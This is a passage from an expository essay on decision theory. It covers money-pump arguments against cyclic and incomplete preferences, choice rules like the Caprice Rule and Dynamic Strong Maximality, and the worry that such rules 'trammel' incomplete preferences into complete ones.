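- three lumps for two cents over one lump for free
- one lump for free over two lumps for one cent
- two lumps for one cent over three lumps for two cents

One fee is enough to turn the pattern A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A into a strict cycle. If A− is A minus a fee, with A ≻ A− ≻ B, and the fee is also enough to make the agent prefer C to A−, then B ≻ C ≻ A− ≻ B. The Upfront Money Pump works on this cycle.

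The step from indifference to preference may beg the question, because it assumes that if X ∼ Y, then X is preferred to Y minus a fee, which is a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1. Gustafsson replies that indifference of this kind behaves like a preferential gap, so the money pump he uses against incomplete preferences also works here. The argument against this traveler is therefore only as strong as the argument against incomplete preferences.

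Gustafsson's alternative argument uses chance instead of fees. Suppose three coffee machines add sugar according to the color of a light that comes on at random.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine 1 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Machine 2 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Machine 3 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

Machine 1 is better than machine 2 if the light is red, and the two taste the same to her otherwise. Likewise, machine 2 is better than machine 3 only if the light is blue, and machine 3 is better than machine 1 only if it is green. If she prefers any gamble that is better in one event and no worse in any other, her strict preferences over the machines form a cycle. This argument doesn't assume that fees break indifference, but she could resist it by judging each machine by its overall odds, which are identical if the colors are equally likely. Gustafsson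 also concedes that the dominance principle used here may partly assume what his later argument for independence is meant to prove.

For A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, he has a pump with a weaker assumption, that improving one of two equally ranked options doesn't make it worse than the other. The agent starts with A and can pay to end the offers, which leaves her with A−. If she refuses, she is offered B, then a slightly improved C, and finally an ordinary C. She is indifferent between A and C, so she might accept the ordinary C at the last step. To avoid that risk, she would take the improved C one step earlier. But she prefers B to the improved C, so she would take B when it was offered, and she prefers A− to B, so she pays at the start. This pump doesn't work on the coffee drinker, and it relies on the agent being cautious about her own later choices. An agent who was sure she would keep A at the end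 might not pay.

### How large can the loss get?

In the basic Upfront Money Pump, the dean can't charge more than the candidate would pay to have A rather than B. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz remove this limit by extending the series of offers. The dean first asks for $1,000,000.02 to let the candidate keep A. If he refuses, he can have B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on, a cent less each time. The last offer is C for one cent, and if he refuses everything, he keeps A for free. Suppose that, whatever the prices, he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A even when the preferred contract costs a cent more. He would then accept the last offer. At the offer before it, he would be choosing between B for two cents and C for one, so he would take B. Working back through more than 100 million offers in this way, he finds that he should pay the initial $1,000,000.02.

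That assumes a great deal about his preferences, since growing poorer could change them. If his preferences stop being cyclic once he has lost $500, the argument no longer supports a demand for a million. Similarly, in Rabinowicz's pump, an agent with n options pays n × k fees over k full rounds only if no number of past payments would reverse its preferences. We would need experiments to find out whether people or language models have cycles this stable.

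The loss can also be zero. The forum essay *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* imagines an agent whose preferences are too weak to justify even the smallest payment. A swindler could ask for a tiny chance of a payment instead, but the essay points out that no physical device can produce arbitrarily small probabilities. A commenter suggested that a one-in-a-billion lottery ticket would be cheap enough in practice. The reply was that this depends only on the agent's preferences. The agent would still trade around the cycle for free as often as anyone asked, so it could lose time, but it would behave almost exactly like an agent that is indifferent between the options.

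A candidate who refuses every trade also loses no money, but he misses trades he would like, such as the one for C at node 3. He could instead refuse only to pay for something he could have kept for free. In the Upfront Money Pump, this policy has the same drawback as self-regulation, since he is likely to end up with B.

### Are some cycles worth keeping?

People can have good reasons for cyclic preferences. In an example from George Schumm, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. To her, the second box has a nicer blue ball than the first, the third has a nicer green ball than the second, and the first has a nicer red ball than the third. In each comparison, the other two colors look the same to her because she can't distinguish similar shades. She therefore prefers the box with the nicer ball each time, and her preferences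 form a cycle.

Rabinowicz uses such cases to argue that being exploitable doesn't by itself prove an agent irrational, because a preference can have bad consequences and still be well grounded. He compares the cyclic agent to a married couple. Suppose a wife prefers a blue car to a red one and a red car to a green one, while her husband prefers green to blue. A dealer can charge her to swap their red car for a blue one, charge him to swap the blue one for a green one, and charge her again to get the red one back. Neither spouse has irrational preferences. Gustafsson rejects a similar comparison by the philosopher Brian Hedden, because the people in it want different things, whereas the candidate has the same preferences at every node and should be able to cooperate with himself.

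An agent with cyclic preferences can sometimes still choose sensibly. In 2013 Gustafsson revived the old complaint that Mr. S. prefers another job to whichever one he takes. Levy replies that preferences between pairs needn't determine what someone prefers when all three options are available. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if some option is still worth choosing from the whole set. But an agent with a benign cycle is just as easy to money-pump, because the dean only ever offers two options at a time.

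Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, published in 1990, shows that cyclic preferences can ruin an agent even if no one exploits them. A man wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each increase earns him money and adds so little pain that he always prefers the next setting to the current one. If he follows these preferences one step at a time, he ends up rich and in agony at 1,000, though he would rather be at 0 with no pain and no money.

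In *Choosing Well* (2023), Chrisoula Andreou defends the man's preferences but argues that he would be mistaken to act on them at every step. She says people judge options to be good, acceptable or terrible, as well as comparing them. No single increase clearly takes the man from a good situation to a merely acceptable one, but the whole series takes him from good to terrible. On her account, rationality applies to the series and requires him not to end up in a worse category than necessary.

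Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, replies that the self-torturer can reach the same conclusion without these categories. She uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes A− in the dean's scheme because A beats both A− and everything that A− beats. In the same way, a setting with mild pain and a good sum of money should exclude the agonizing ones. He has to apply the rule to all the settings he could end up with. If he applies it only to the next increase, he has just two options and prefers the higher setting, so the rule doesn't help.

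Thoma doesn't think preferences are the final standard, though. They usually result from deliberation, and they can misrepresent what a person cares about. Someone who cares about the money would still be making a mistake by paying it and getting nothing in return, even if they had somehow come to prefer A− to A.

On either Andreou's or Thoma's account, the self-torturer can keep his cyclic preferences and still avoid disaster, but at some setting he must refuse an increase that he prefers to accept. Neither account specifies a single setting at which he should stop, so he has to choose one himself and resist the next increase, even though he will hardly notice the extra pain.

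## How can an agent that cannot rank two options be made to pay?

The job candidate gets into trouble because there is always another contract he prefers. But the student torn between medicine and music never prefers switching careers to staying where she is, so the dean's method doesn't work on her. A swindler who wants her money has to exploit her willingness to choose either career.

A is a place in medicine and B is a place in music. A− is A minus $100, A−− is A minus $200, and B− is B minus $100. Within each career she prefers more money to less, so A ≻ A− ≻ A−− and B ≻ B−. But none of these fees makes her prefer one career to the other, so she has a preferential gap between every version of A and every version of B.

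A gap that a small fee could close would make no practical difference. Gustafsson points out that relabeling all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps would make her no easier to exploit. In the small-improvement argument, philosophers conclude that some preferences are incomplete because an extra $100 doesn't settle the choice. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) treats this as one of three related arguments and derives the exact conditions under which they reveal incompleteness. It suggests that this pattern of preferences threatens rational choice only if the agent's preferences are complete. The student would then be indifferent between music and medicine, and between music and medicine plus $100, but would prefer medicine with the $100 to medicine without it, which violates transitivity.

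An agent may also be unable to rank two options because it has little evidence about them. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, imagine a patient choosing between a procedure that works half the time and a new one whose chance of success nobody knows. On some theories, including those of Isaac Levi and Truman Bewley, the patient may neither prefer one procedure nor regard them as equally good. Elga and Gustafsson cite Gustafsson's 2022 book and his newer paper *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, still forthcoming in January 2026, for the argument that incomplete preferences expose people to money pumps.

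### Two swaps across a gap

The simplest scheme is the student's pair of swaps from medicine to music and back, which Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump.

```
Node 1: holding medicine. Swap it for music?
 ├─ no:  keep medicine (A)
 └─ yes: Node 2: holding music. Swap it for medicine minus $100?
          ├─ no:  keep music (B)
          └─ yes: end with medicine minus $100 (A−)
```

This pump is non-forcing, and it's also a poor scheme for the swindler. If the agent decides each swap by tossing a coin, he has a one in four chance of making $100 and the same chance of trading his place in music for her place in medicine. If music is worth $200 more to him than medicine, he loses $25 on average.

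A cautious student wouldn't make the first swap at all. Gustafsson states this kind of caution as a rule, *precautionary backward induction*. Call an outcome "allowed" if the agent could reach it without making an irrational choice along the way. Under the rule, it is irrational to choose X over Y if both of these conditions hold:

- Some allowed outcome of X is worse than some allowed outcome of Y.
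- No allowed outcome of Y is worse than any allowed outcome of X.

If the student swaps medicine for music, she may end up with music or with medicine minus $100. If she refuses, she keeps medicine, which is better than medicine minus $100 and isn't worse than music. The rule therefore forbids the swap, and she keeps her money.

Caution can't protect her from a scheme that Peter Hammond described in 1988, which Gustafsson calls the Dual-Souring Money Pump. She must first choose between two pairs of options, and then pick one option from that pair. One pair offers music for free or medicine for $100, and the other offers medicine for free or music for $100. Whichever pair she chooses, she may then pay $100 for a career that the other pair offered for free. But her preferences still don't force her to pay, and the swindler may again only swap one place for the other.

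### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson constructs a forcing pump that exploits the student's caution. The student starts with her place in medicine and gets at most four offers. The swindler makes the next offer only if she refuses the current one.

```
Node 1: holding medicine. Pay $100 to end the offers?
 ├─ yes: end with medicine minus $100 (A−)
 └─ no:  Node 2: Pay $200 to end the offers?
          ├─ yes: end with medicine minus $200 (A−−)
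          └─ no:  Node 3: Swap medicine for music?
                   ├─ yes: end with music (B)
                   └─ no:  Node 4: Swap medicine for music minus $100?
                            ├─ yes: end with music minus $100 (B−)
                            └─ no:  keep medicine (A)
```

She reasons backward from the last offer.

| Node | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
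| 4 | B− | A | She might do either, because she has a gap between the two. |
| 3 | B | A or B− | She accepts. Refusing might leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and she doesn't prefer A to B. |
| 2 | A−− | B | She might do either, because she has a gap between the two. |
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | She accepts. Refusing might leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and she doesn't prefer B to A−. |

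So she pays $100 at node 1, although she could have kept medicine for free by refusing all four offers. A myopic student would have refused to pay, because she would have compared medicine with medicine minus $100.

As in the Upfront Money Pump, the student doesn't have to trust herself to choose well after a mistake. Suppose that she could refuse the first three offers without making one. She might then take music minus $100 at node 4, so turning down music at node 3 would have been a mistake after all. Therefore, if she reached node 3 without a mistake, she would take music. She might then pay the $200 at node 2, so refusing to pay $100 at node 1 would be a mistake. The remaining possibility is that refusing to pay the $200 is itself a mistake. She would then certainly pay it at node 2, so she should pay $100 at node 1 instead.

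### The case for caution

Most of the premises are the same as in Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences. The main addition is caution, which he doesn't simply assume. He derives a minimal version of it, strong enough for this pump, by asking what goes wrong when the student makes both swaps in the Single-Souring Money Pump:

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because she knowingly ends up with medicine minus $100 when she could have had medicine.
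2. If her preferences and beliefs are not irrational, at least one of the swaps must be (rational decomposition).
3. Giving up music for medicine minus $100 is not irrational, because only the options she can still reach matter, and she doesn't prefer music (decision-tree separability).
4. Giving up medicine for music must therefore be irrational. This holds even if she would go on to keep music, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she will in fact choose later (future-choice independence).

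In 2012 Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample to step 2. Suppose the student is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts music above both medicine and medicine minus $100, and the other puts music below both. Swapping medicine for music makes sense on the first ranking, and swapping music for medicine minus $100 makes sense on the second. Neither swap seems irrational, but together they leave her with medicine minus $100, which is worse than medicine on both rankings. Gustafsson replies that a ban on making both swaps is useless unless it gives her a reason to stop at some point. If she has a reason to stop once she holds music, then paying to return to medicine is irrational, and step 2 holds.

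This reply makes the argument depend more on step 3, because it seems natural for her to remember, when she holds music, that medicine used to be free. Gustafsson considers a student who assumes that her past choices were rational. Giving up medicine was rational only if she wasn't going to buy it back, so she concludes that she must keep music. He objects that free medicine is no longer available, so having given it up is a sunk cost. He also thinks that if she ends up with medicine minus $100, she would regret giving up medicine rather than music, because she prefers medicine, but not music, to what she has. An agent that keeps track of refused options, as Thornley suggests in *There are no coherence theorems*, would reject step 3.

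Gustafsson once rejected step 4. In 2016 he argued that giving up medicine for music is irrational if the student then pays to go back, but permissible if she keeps music. He now objects that this makes the rationality of a choice depend on later events. His objection is appealing when she can't control those events, since a sensible bet doesn't become foolish because it loses. It's less obviously right when the later event is her own next decision, which she may be able to predict with confidence.

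The pump also depends on the premise that if a small fee on one career leaves the student unable to rank the two, some small fee on the other does too. Gustafsson argues that an agent who cannot rank two options is somewhat perplexed about how they compare, and that this perplexity should remain when a small enough fee is added to either one. If every fee on medicine, however small, made the student prefer music, she would refuse to pay at nodes 1 and 2 and take music for free at node 3.

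This premise seems to hold in ordinary cases. If the student's gap comes from two conflicting rankings, one with medicine above music and the other with music above medicine, a small enough fee on either career reverses neither ranking. Gustafsson considers one possible exception, which is a gap between existing and never existing. There may be no way to make never existing slightly worse. He excludes this case by restricting the premise to outcomes an agent could face in some decision.

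### Why not just keep medicine?

The student can keep her place in medicine by turning down every offer, and she never prefers what the swindler offers. By contrast, if the job candidate refuses the first two offers in the Upfront Money Pump, he will prefer C to A at the last offer, so he has good reason to doubt that he would choose A.

Gustafsson answers that the student has no such preference, but that nothing stops her from taking music minus $100 at node 4. Suppose she planned at the start to refuse every offer. He accepts that the Precaution Money Pump would fail if rationality required her to follow a plan unless she preferred to abandon it, but he sees no reason for such a requirement. When she made the plan, she didn't prefer medicine to music minus $100. Her only reason not to plan on music minus $100 was presumably that she could have music without the fee. By node 4 she has turned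 that down, so that reason no longer applies. Taking music minus $100 would make her refusal at node 3 look foolish, but it wouldn't be a new mistake.

That shows at most that she may abandon her plan, not that she will. Suppose she always keeps what she has when she prefers neither option, and is certain she would do so at node 4. Gustafsson maintains that she should still be cautious. His four steps don't depend on what she expects to choose, so he thinks they should be just as plausible when she is certain. Her certainty would block the argument only if breaking her own rule at node 4 were irrational, and separability rules that out.

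His answer is consistent, but it gives her little reason to pay $100. If she is certain, and correct, that she would keep medicine, she is paying to remove a risk that doesn't exist.

Even a student who is unsure of herself may have no preference for paying. Gustafsson defends the full precautionary rule by arguing that refusing to pay has a possible downside and no upside, since it can't lead to anything she prefers to medicine minus $100. But suppose she is torn between two ways of weighing the careers. On one, music is worth $10,000 more to her than medicine, and on the other it is worth $10,000 less. If she refuses to pay $100 at node 1, she will pay $200 at node 2 with some probability q, and otherwise end up with music. On the weighing that favors music, and counting medicine as zero, the two choices are worth:

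- paying: −$100
- refusing: $10,000 × (1 − q) − $200 × q

On one weighing, refusing is worth more unless q, the probability that she would otherwise pay $200 a moment later, is above about 99%. On the weighing that favors medicine, paying is always worth more. So unless q is that high, she has a gap between paying and refusing, just as she does between the careers, if she prefers one prospect to another only when it is better on both weighings. The precautionary rule lets a small risk of a slightly worse result settle the choice, but her gaps are supposed to remain when one option becomes slightly worse.

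### How much could she lose?

For a student who does follow the precautionary rule, the maximum fee depends on how much medicine must cost her before she stops being undecided and prefers music. If that amount is $10,000, a swindler can ask for $9,998 at node 1 and $9,999 at node 2, and she will pay the $9,998. She would lose much less if the amount were $50.

Gustafsson also sketches a ruinous version, in which the swindler puts further rounds of offers before the original four. One way to build it is to raise every price by $100 in each earlier round. The last three rounds would then look like this:

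| Round | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | If she refuses all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third from last | medicine − $300 | medicine − $400 | music − $200 | music − $300 | next round |
| Second from last | medicine − $200 | medicine − $300 | music − $100 | music − $200 | next round |
| Last | medicine − $100 | medicine − $200 | music | music − $100 | keep medicine |

The student knows she would pay $100 at the start of the last round, so at node 4 of the previous round she is choosing between music minus $200 and medicine minus $100, and she might take either. By the same reasoning as before, she would take music minus $100 at node 3, might do either at node 2, and would pay $200 at node 1. Each extra round adds $100 to what she would pay at the beginning. With 100 rounds, she would immediately pay $10,000 to avoid another 399 offers, even though she could refuse them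 all.

No fee has to be much larger than the others in its round, so this works even if her gap is only a little wider than $200. But the gap has to persist as both careers become more expensive, and she has to apply the precautionary rule through hundreds of offers. Suppose paying more than $5,000 would leave her so short of money that she would prefer medicine for its salary. In any round with prices above that, she would wait for a later round, when medicine is cheaper, so adding more rounds wouldn't raise her loss above $5,000.

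## Which choice rules protect an agent with incomplete preferences?

The student loses money only if she follows Gustafsson's precautionary rule or leaves her undecided choices to chance. Her preferences don't settle whether to take medicine or music, so she needs another way to decide, and she can look for one that doesn't lose her money.

A rule that protects an agent from bad trades might also make her miss good ones, so it has to work in two situations. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, she can swap medicine for music and then music for medicine minus $100. In the single-sweetening tree, the last swap gives her medicine plus $100 instead.

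```
Node 1: holding medicine. Swap it for music?
 ├─ no:  keep medicine (A)
 └─ yes: Node 2: holding music. Swap it for medicine plus $100?
          ├─ no:  keep music (B)
          └─ yes: end with medicine plus $100 (A+)
```

She has no preference between music and any of these versions of medicine, so she would make a mistake only by ending up with A− in the souring tree or A in the sweetening tree. Here is how four choice rules perform in these trees.

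| Rule | What it tells her | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious default | Trade only for something you prefer to what you have | A | A |
| Caprice Rule | Never settle for something worse than an option you turned down or could still get | A or B | A+ or B |
| Conservative rule | Follow your plan unless you prefer to deviate | A or B, if she planned well | A+ or B, if she planned well |
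| Dynamic Strong Maximality | Choose a plan that is acceptable now and, if possible, was acceptable at the start | A or B | A+ or B |

### Keeping what you have

Economists use the cautious default to explain why people tend to keep what they own. For example, someone who can't rank two insurance policies will stay with the one she has. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, credits the rule to Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler.

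Wentworth suggested the same rule for artificial agents. It protects the student in the souring tree because she never accepts the swap to music. It also protects her from the Precaution Money Pump because she prefers none of its four offers to the place she already holds.

In the sweetening tree, however, refusing music costs her $100. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, uses pizza to illustrate the problem. Someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. If he has a mushroom pizza and follows the cautious default, he turns down anchovy, so he can't later swap it for pepperoni.

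The student can miss out on much more money if she judges each swap alone than if she looks ahead. Suppose she would need an extra $10,000 to prefer medicine to music. If she judges each swap alone, she refuses to swap medicine for music even when the next offer is medicine plus $1 million. If she looks ahead, she takes music because she predicts that she would accept the next offer. But if the next offer is medicine plus $9,000, she predicts that she would turn it down, so she doesn't make the first swap. She therefore never misses out on more than $10,000 in this tree if she looks ahead, though she could miss out on that much again whenever a similar pair of offers came along.

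The cautious default also works only when the agent already has an option she can keep. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses a puzzle by Brian Hedden in which she doesn't. On Monday, a traveler sees two boxes, one with tickets for a safari and the other with tickets for a scuba holiday. She must put $50 in one of them, and on Tuesday she takes one box. She can't rank the holidays, and adding $50 to either one doesn't make her prefer it. If she puts the money in the safari box and then takes the scuba box, she misses out on $50 she could have had with the same holiday. The cautious default can't help her because she doesn't own either holiday on Tuesday morning.

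### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley's Caprice Rule deals with both trees and the boxes. It excludes any series of trades if another available series leads to something the agent prefers, and it lets her choose arbitrarily among the rest.

In the souring tree, this means that a student who has turned down medicine can't choose medicine minus $100. In the sweetening tree, she can't choose medicine while medicine plus $100 is available. The traveler who put her $50 in the safari box turned down scuba plus $50, so she can't choose scuba without the money.

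Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent choose against her preferences. Suppose she gives up A and must then choose between B and C. The rule could conflict with her preferences if it excluded B for being worse than A, and she preferred B to C. But C would then be worse than A too, so she would have kept A if she had looked ahead. This argument assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming, and that she can reason backward from the last one.

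Following the rule costs her no money, but she has to remember what she has refused. The rule also restricts her choices. She has no preference between medicine and music, yet in the sweetening tree she must swap medicine for music, because refusing would leave her with plain medicine. Restrictions like this have led critics to suspect that the rule gradually completes an agent's preferences.

### Following a plan until you prefer something else

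Rabinowicz's conservative rule requires a plan instead of a list of refused options. Suppose the student enters the souring tree planning to swap medicine for music and stop there. When the swindler offers her medicine minus $100, she doesn't prefer it to music, so she sticks to her plan and refuses.

The rule protects her only if she starts with a good plan. If she enters the sweetening tree planning to refuse every swap, and she compares medicine only with music, she finds no reason to deviate and misses the $100. She therefore has to start by comparing the results of all the available plans and discarding any plan whose result is worse than another's.

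Even with a good plan, the conservative rule is stricter than it needs to be. A student who plans to end up with medicine plus $100 can keep music if she learns something that makes her prefer it, but not on a whim. The Caprice Rule would let her keep music on a whim as well, and she would lose nothing by her own standards.

For the same reason, the conservative rule doesn't help the job candidate with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson points out that it fails against the Upfront Money Pump, in which the dean asks for money before making any other offer. The candidate could plan to refuse everything, but when the dean offered him C for A, he would prefer to accept. To keep to his plan, he would have to choose against his preference, which the rule never requires.

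### Dynamic Strong Maximality

The Caprice Rule relies on transitive preferences, but some people think an agent with incomplete preferences can reasonably have intransitive ones. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, gives the example of a teacher who knows her students' abilities only approximately.

| | Maths | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
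| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if their two ranges don't overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths, and neither is clearly better at English, so she ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is better than Bob at maths, but Bob is better than Carol at English, so she ranks Carol and Bob equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Richard Bradley argues that she may do so but doesn't have to, because her evidence doesn't distinguish the two.

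He replaces transitivity with a weaker condition, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed in 1976. Decision theorists call it Suzumura consistency or *strong acyclicity*:

If X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

Strong acyclicity requires that no circle of preferences and indifferences contain a strict preference. The teacher and the student satisfy this condition, but the job candidate and the coffee drinker who cares only about taste don't. An agent's preferences are strongly acyclic exactly when she could fill in the gaps to get a complete and transitive ranking without reversing any preference she already has. If her preferences have no gaps, strong acyclicity is equivalent to transitivity.

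Richard Bradley pairs this condition with a choice rule called *strong maximality*. The agent first crosses out every option that she likes less than some other option. Then she crosses out anything she ranks equal to an option she has already crossed out, and repeats this until she can cross out nothing more. If the teacher has one prize to award, she crosses out Bob because she prefers Ann, and then Carol because she ranks Carol equal to Bob. Ordinary maximality stops after crossing out Bob, so it would let her give the prize to Carol. For agents with transitive preferences, such as the student, the two rules always allow the same choices.

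The coffee drinker can't use strong maximality because it rules out all her options. She crosses out one lump because three is better, then two because it's equal to one, and then three because it's equal to two. Richard Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, strong maximality always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if her preferences are strongly acyclic.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) adapts the rule to a series of choices. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every node she might reach. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, she may follow a plan at a given node if and only if it meets two conditions:

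- The plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- No other plan that meets this condition was strongly maximal at the start, unless this one was too.

Suppose the traveler has put her $50 in the safari box. On Tuesday, she can't rank safari plus $50 against scuba without the money, so both are strongly maximal. But on Monday she could also have had scuba plus $50, so scuba without the money wasn't strongly maximal then. She must therefore take the safari box.

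The same reasoning protects the student from the Precaution Money Pump. Of the five possible results, only medicine and music are strongly maximal at the start, so she refuses to pay $100 or $200 to end the offers. If she then turns down music too, she must choose between keeping medicine and taking music minus $100. She keeps medicine, because only medicine was acceptable at the start.

The rule's main drawback is the work of comparing plans. If an agent faces 20 offers in a row and every combination of answers leads to a different result, she has over a million (2²⁰) results to compare. The Caprice Rule requires as many comparisons if she applies it in full. For an agent with transitive preferences who knows every offer in advance, the two rules allow the same final results. Petersen's version is more general because it covers intransitive preferences like the teacher's and, with some extra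 assumptions, decisions that involve chance.

### When does the protection hold?

Petersen proves separate results for myopic, naive and sophisticated agents. All of them concern strongly acyclic preferences and finite decision trees.

| How the agent chooses | Rule | Is there chance involved? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | Strong maximality | No | Her preferences can't force a sure loss, but she may still accept one |
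| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | No | She can reach every result that was acceptable at the start, and no others |
| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Yes, under three assumptions | A plan is acceptable later exactly when it was acceptable earlier |
| Sophisticated | Strong maximality | No | She may end up with a result that was unacceptable at the start |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | No | She reaches a result that was acceptable at the start |
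| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Yes, under two assumptions | A plan is acceptable later exactly when it was acceptable earlier |

The result for myopic agents follows from strong acyclicity. Each trade that the agent's preferences require moves her to something she prefers. If a series of these trades left her with less than she started with, her preferences would form a cycle, which strong acyclicity rules out. This doesn't contradict Gustafsson's claim that the Precaution Money Pump is forcing, because that pump works only on agents who look ahead and follow his precautionary rule. But a myopic student could still end up with medicine minus $100 in the souring tree, through choices that her preferences allow but don't require.

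Dynamic Strong Maximality removes that risk. When an agent knows the whole tree, this is hardly surprising, as Petersen acknowledges, because the rule refers back to what was acceptable at the start. The results with chance are more informative. They need these assumptions:

- The agent evaluates a plan by averaging over the events that might occur, weighted by their probabilities. If she is torn between several utility functions, she does this for each.
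- Her preferences between plans don't change as she moves through the tree.
- For naive agents only, the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it.

A sponsor who gives scholarships only to students he predicts will stay in medicine would violate the last assumption, because a student's chance of a scholarship would depend on her later plans. The result for naive students wouldn't apply, but the result for sophisticated students still would. A student to whom either result applies may accept a sensible gamble and lose, but she won't follow a plan when she could have followed one she preferred.

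Sophisticated agents need an extra step when they can't predict their own choices. If the student might take either of two options later, she works out what she should do now in each case and compares the results. Rabinowicz proposed this "splitting" procedure in 1995. Petersen shows that splitting and strong maximality alone are not enough to protect an agent.

Suppose the teacher can give the prize to Ann now, or wait and choose between Bob and Carol. If she expects to choose Carol, she compares Ann only with Carol and finds them unranked, so she may decide to wait. That comparison leaves out Bob, although his presence was the reason to exclude Carol. Dynamic Strong Maximality avoids this problem by checking each plan against all three students.

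Wentworth doubts that we can learn much from small decision trees about a world in which an agent might face many other trades. Petersen replies that the proofs make no assumptions about the number of choices or options. But the proofs do assume that some tree correctly represents the agent's situation and that the agent applies the rule to that tree, which is demanding for an agent that doesn't know what offers are coming.

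### Are refused options sunk costs?

When the student holds music, the Caprice Rule, the conservative rule and Dynamic Strong Maximality can all make her refuse medicine minus $100 because she could have had a free place in medicine earlier. Gustafsson regards that free place as a sunk cost by then.

Elga has made a similar objection to following plans, and Seamus Bradley applies it to the traveler. A second traveler with the same preferences, who never put money in a box, might be offered a choice between safari plus $50 and scuba. She may take either, whereas the first traveler must take the safari. It seems odd that two people with the same preferences and options should face different rational requirements.

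Defenders of these rules can reply that the rules never require an agent to choose against a preference. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent chooses only among plans that are already acceptable, and the conservative rule stops applying as soon as the agent prefers to deviate. The student's preferences don't tell her whether to keep music, so she has to decide on some other basis. She could toss a coin, but she does better by considering what she gave up.

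*Choices without preferences* (2025) similarly argues that people can act effectively on incomplete preferences by sticking with what they have, or by making an arbitrary choice and staying consistent with it. It connects these policies with several apparent errors, including the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to continue with something because they have already invested in it.

This reply doesn't show that the student would be irrational to break her rule. Seamus Bradley describes the disagreement as a conflict between three claims:

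- Rational preferences can be incomplete.
- An agent may choose any option to which she prefers no other.
- It is irrational to put the $50 in one box and take the other.

Gustafsson denies that rational preferences can be incomplete. Hedden accepts that the traveler may take the box without the money. Seamus Bradley argues that an option can be impermissible even if the agent prefers no other option to it.

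An agent that only wants to avoid losses doesn't have to settle this dispute. Gustafsson himself says that the conservative rule violates decision-tree separability only if the rule is a requirement of rationality. If the student follows it as a habit, she makes one of the choices her preferences leave open. The same is true of the Caprice Rule and Dynamic Strong Maximality when they lead her to keep music.

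Even an imperfect habit can prevent most of the loss. Suppose she tosses a coin over the first swap in the souring tree, then remembers to refuse medicine minus $100 19 times out of 20. Her average loss falls from $25 to ½ × 1/20 × $100, or $2.50.

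## Does a protective rule turn incomplete preferences into complete ones?

A student gives up medicine for music and then refuses to switch to medicine minus $100. She keeps her money, but she acts as if she preferred music to medicine minus $100. If her rule kept settling choices like this one, she might end up choosing exactly as someone with complete preferences would, and so avoid losing money only by giving up her incomplete preferences.

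Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses the term *trammelling* for the worry that a protective rule turns incomplete preferences into complete ones. This matters a great deal to anyone who has a reason to want incomplete preferences, such as a designer who gives them to a machine on purpose, but it needn't bother someone who only wants to avoid losses.

### One choice settles the next

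Dynamic Strong Maximality is the rule that favors plans that were acceptable at the start. In the souring tree, it allows the student to keep medicine or to stop at music. Once she holds music, the rule requires her to keep it. Someone who repeatedly saw only her second choice would conclude that she ranks music above medicine minus $100.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this conclusion confuses what an agent may do with what it must do and what it actually does. At the start, the student may aim for medicine or music, and she doesn't have to aim for either. Medicine minus $100 was never acceptable, because medicine was available without the $100 loss. When she refuses it, she is only carrying out the plan she picked. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end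 up, but it still chose its direction arbitrarily.

Adding more choices at the end doesn't change this if the student knew they might come, because they belong to the same decision tree and her original plan already covers them. But this part of the case against trammelling is a conceptual argument, and it doesn't work for an agent that never considered some of the offers it later receives.

### Offers nobody expected

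Suppose the student chooses music over medicine, believing the choice is final, and then unexpectedly gets a chance to switch to medicine for free. She may still take either, because both were among her original options. Petersen proves that whenever unexpected choices add no new final results and chance plays no part, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among everything that was acceptable at the start.

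If the unexpected offer is medicine minus $100, the outcome is new, and the original rule doesn't tell her to refuse it. Petersen extends the rule so that the agent also avoids anything worse than an option it knew it could have had. The student must then keep music, even though she has no preference between music and medicine minus $100 and didn't foresee this choice when she made her plan. This is real trammelling, but it has a limit.

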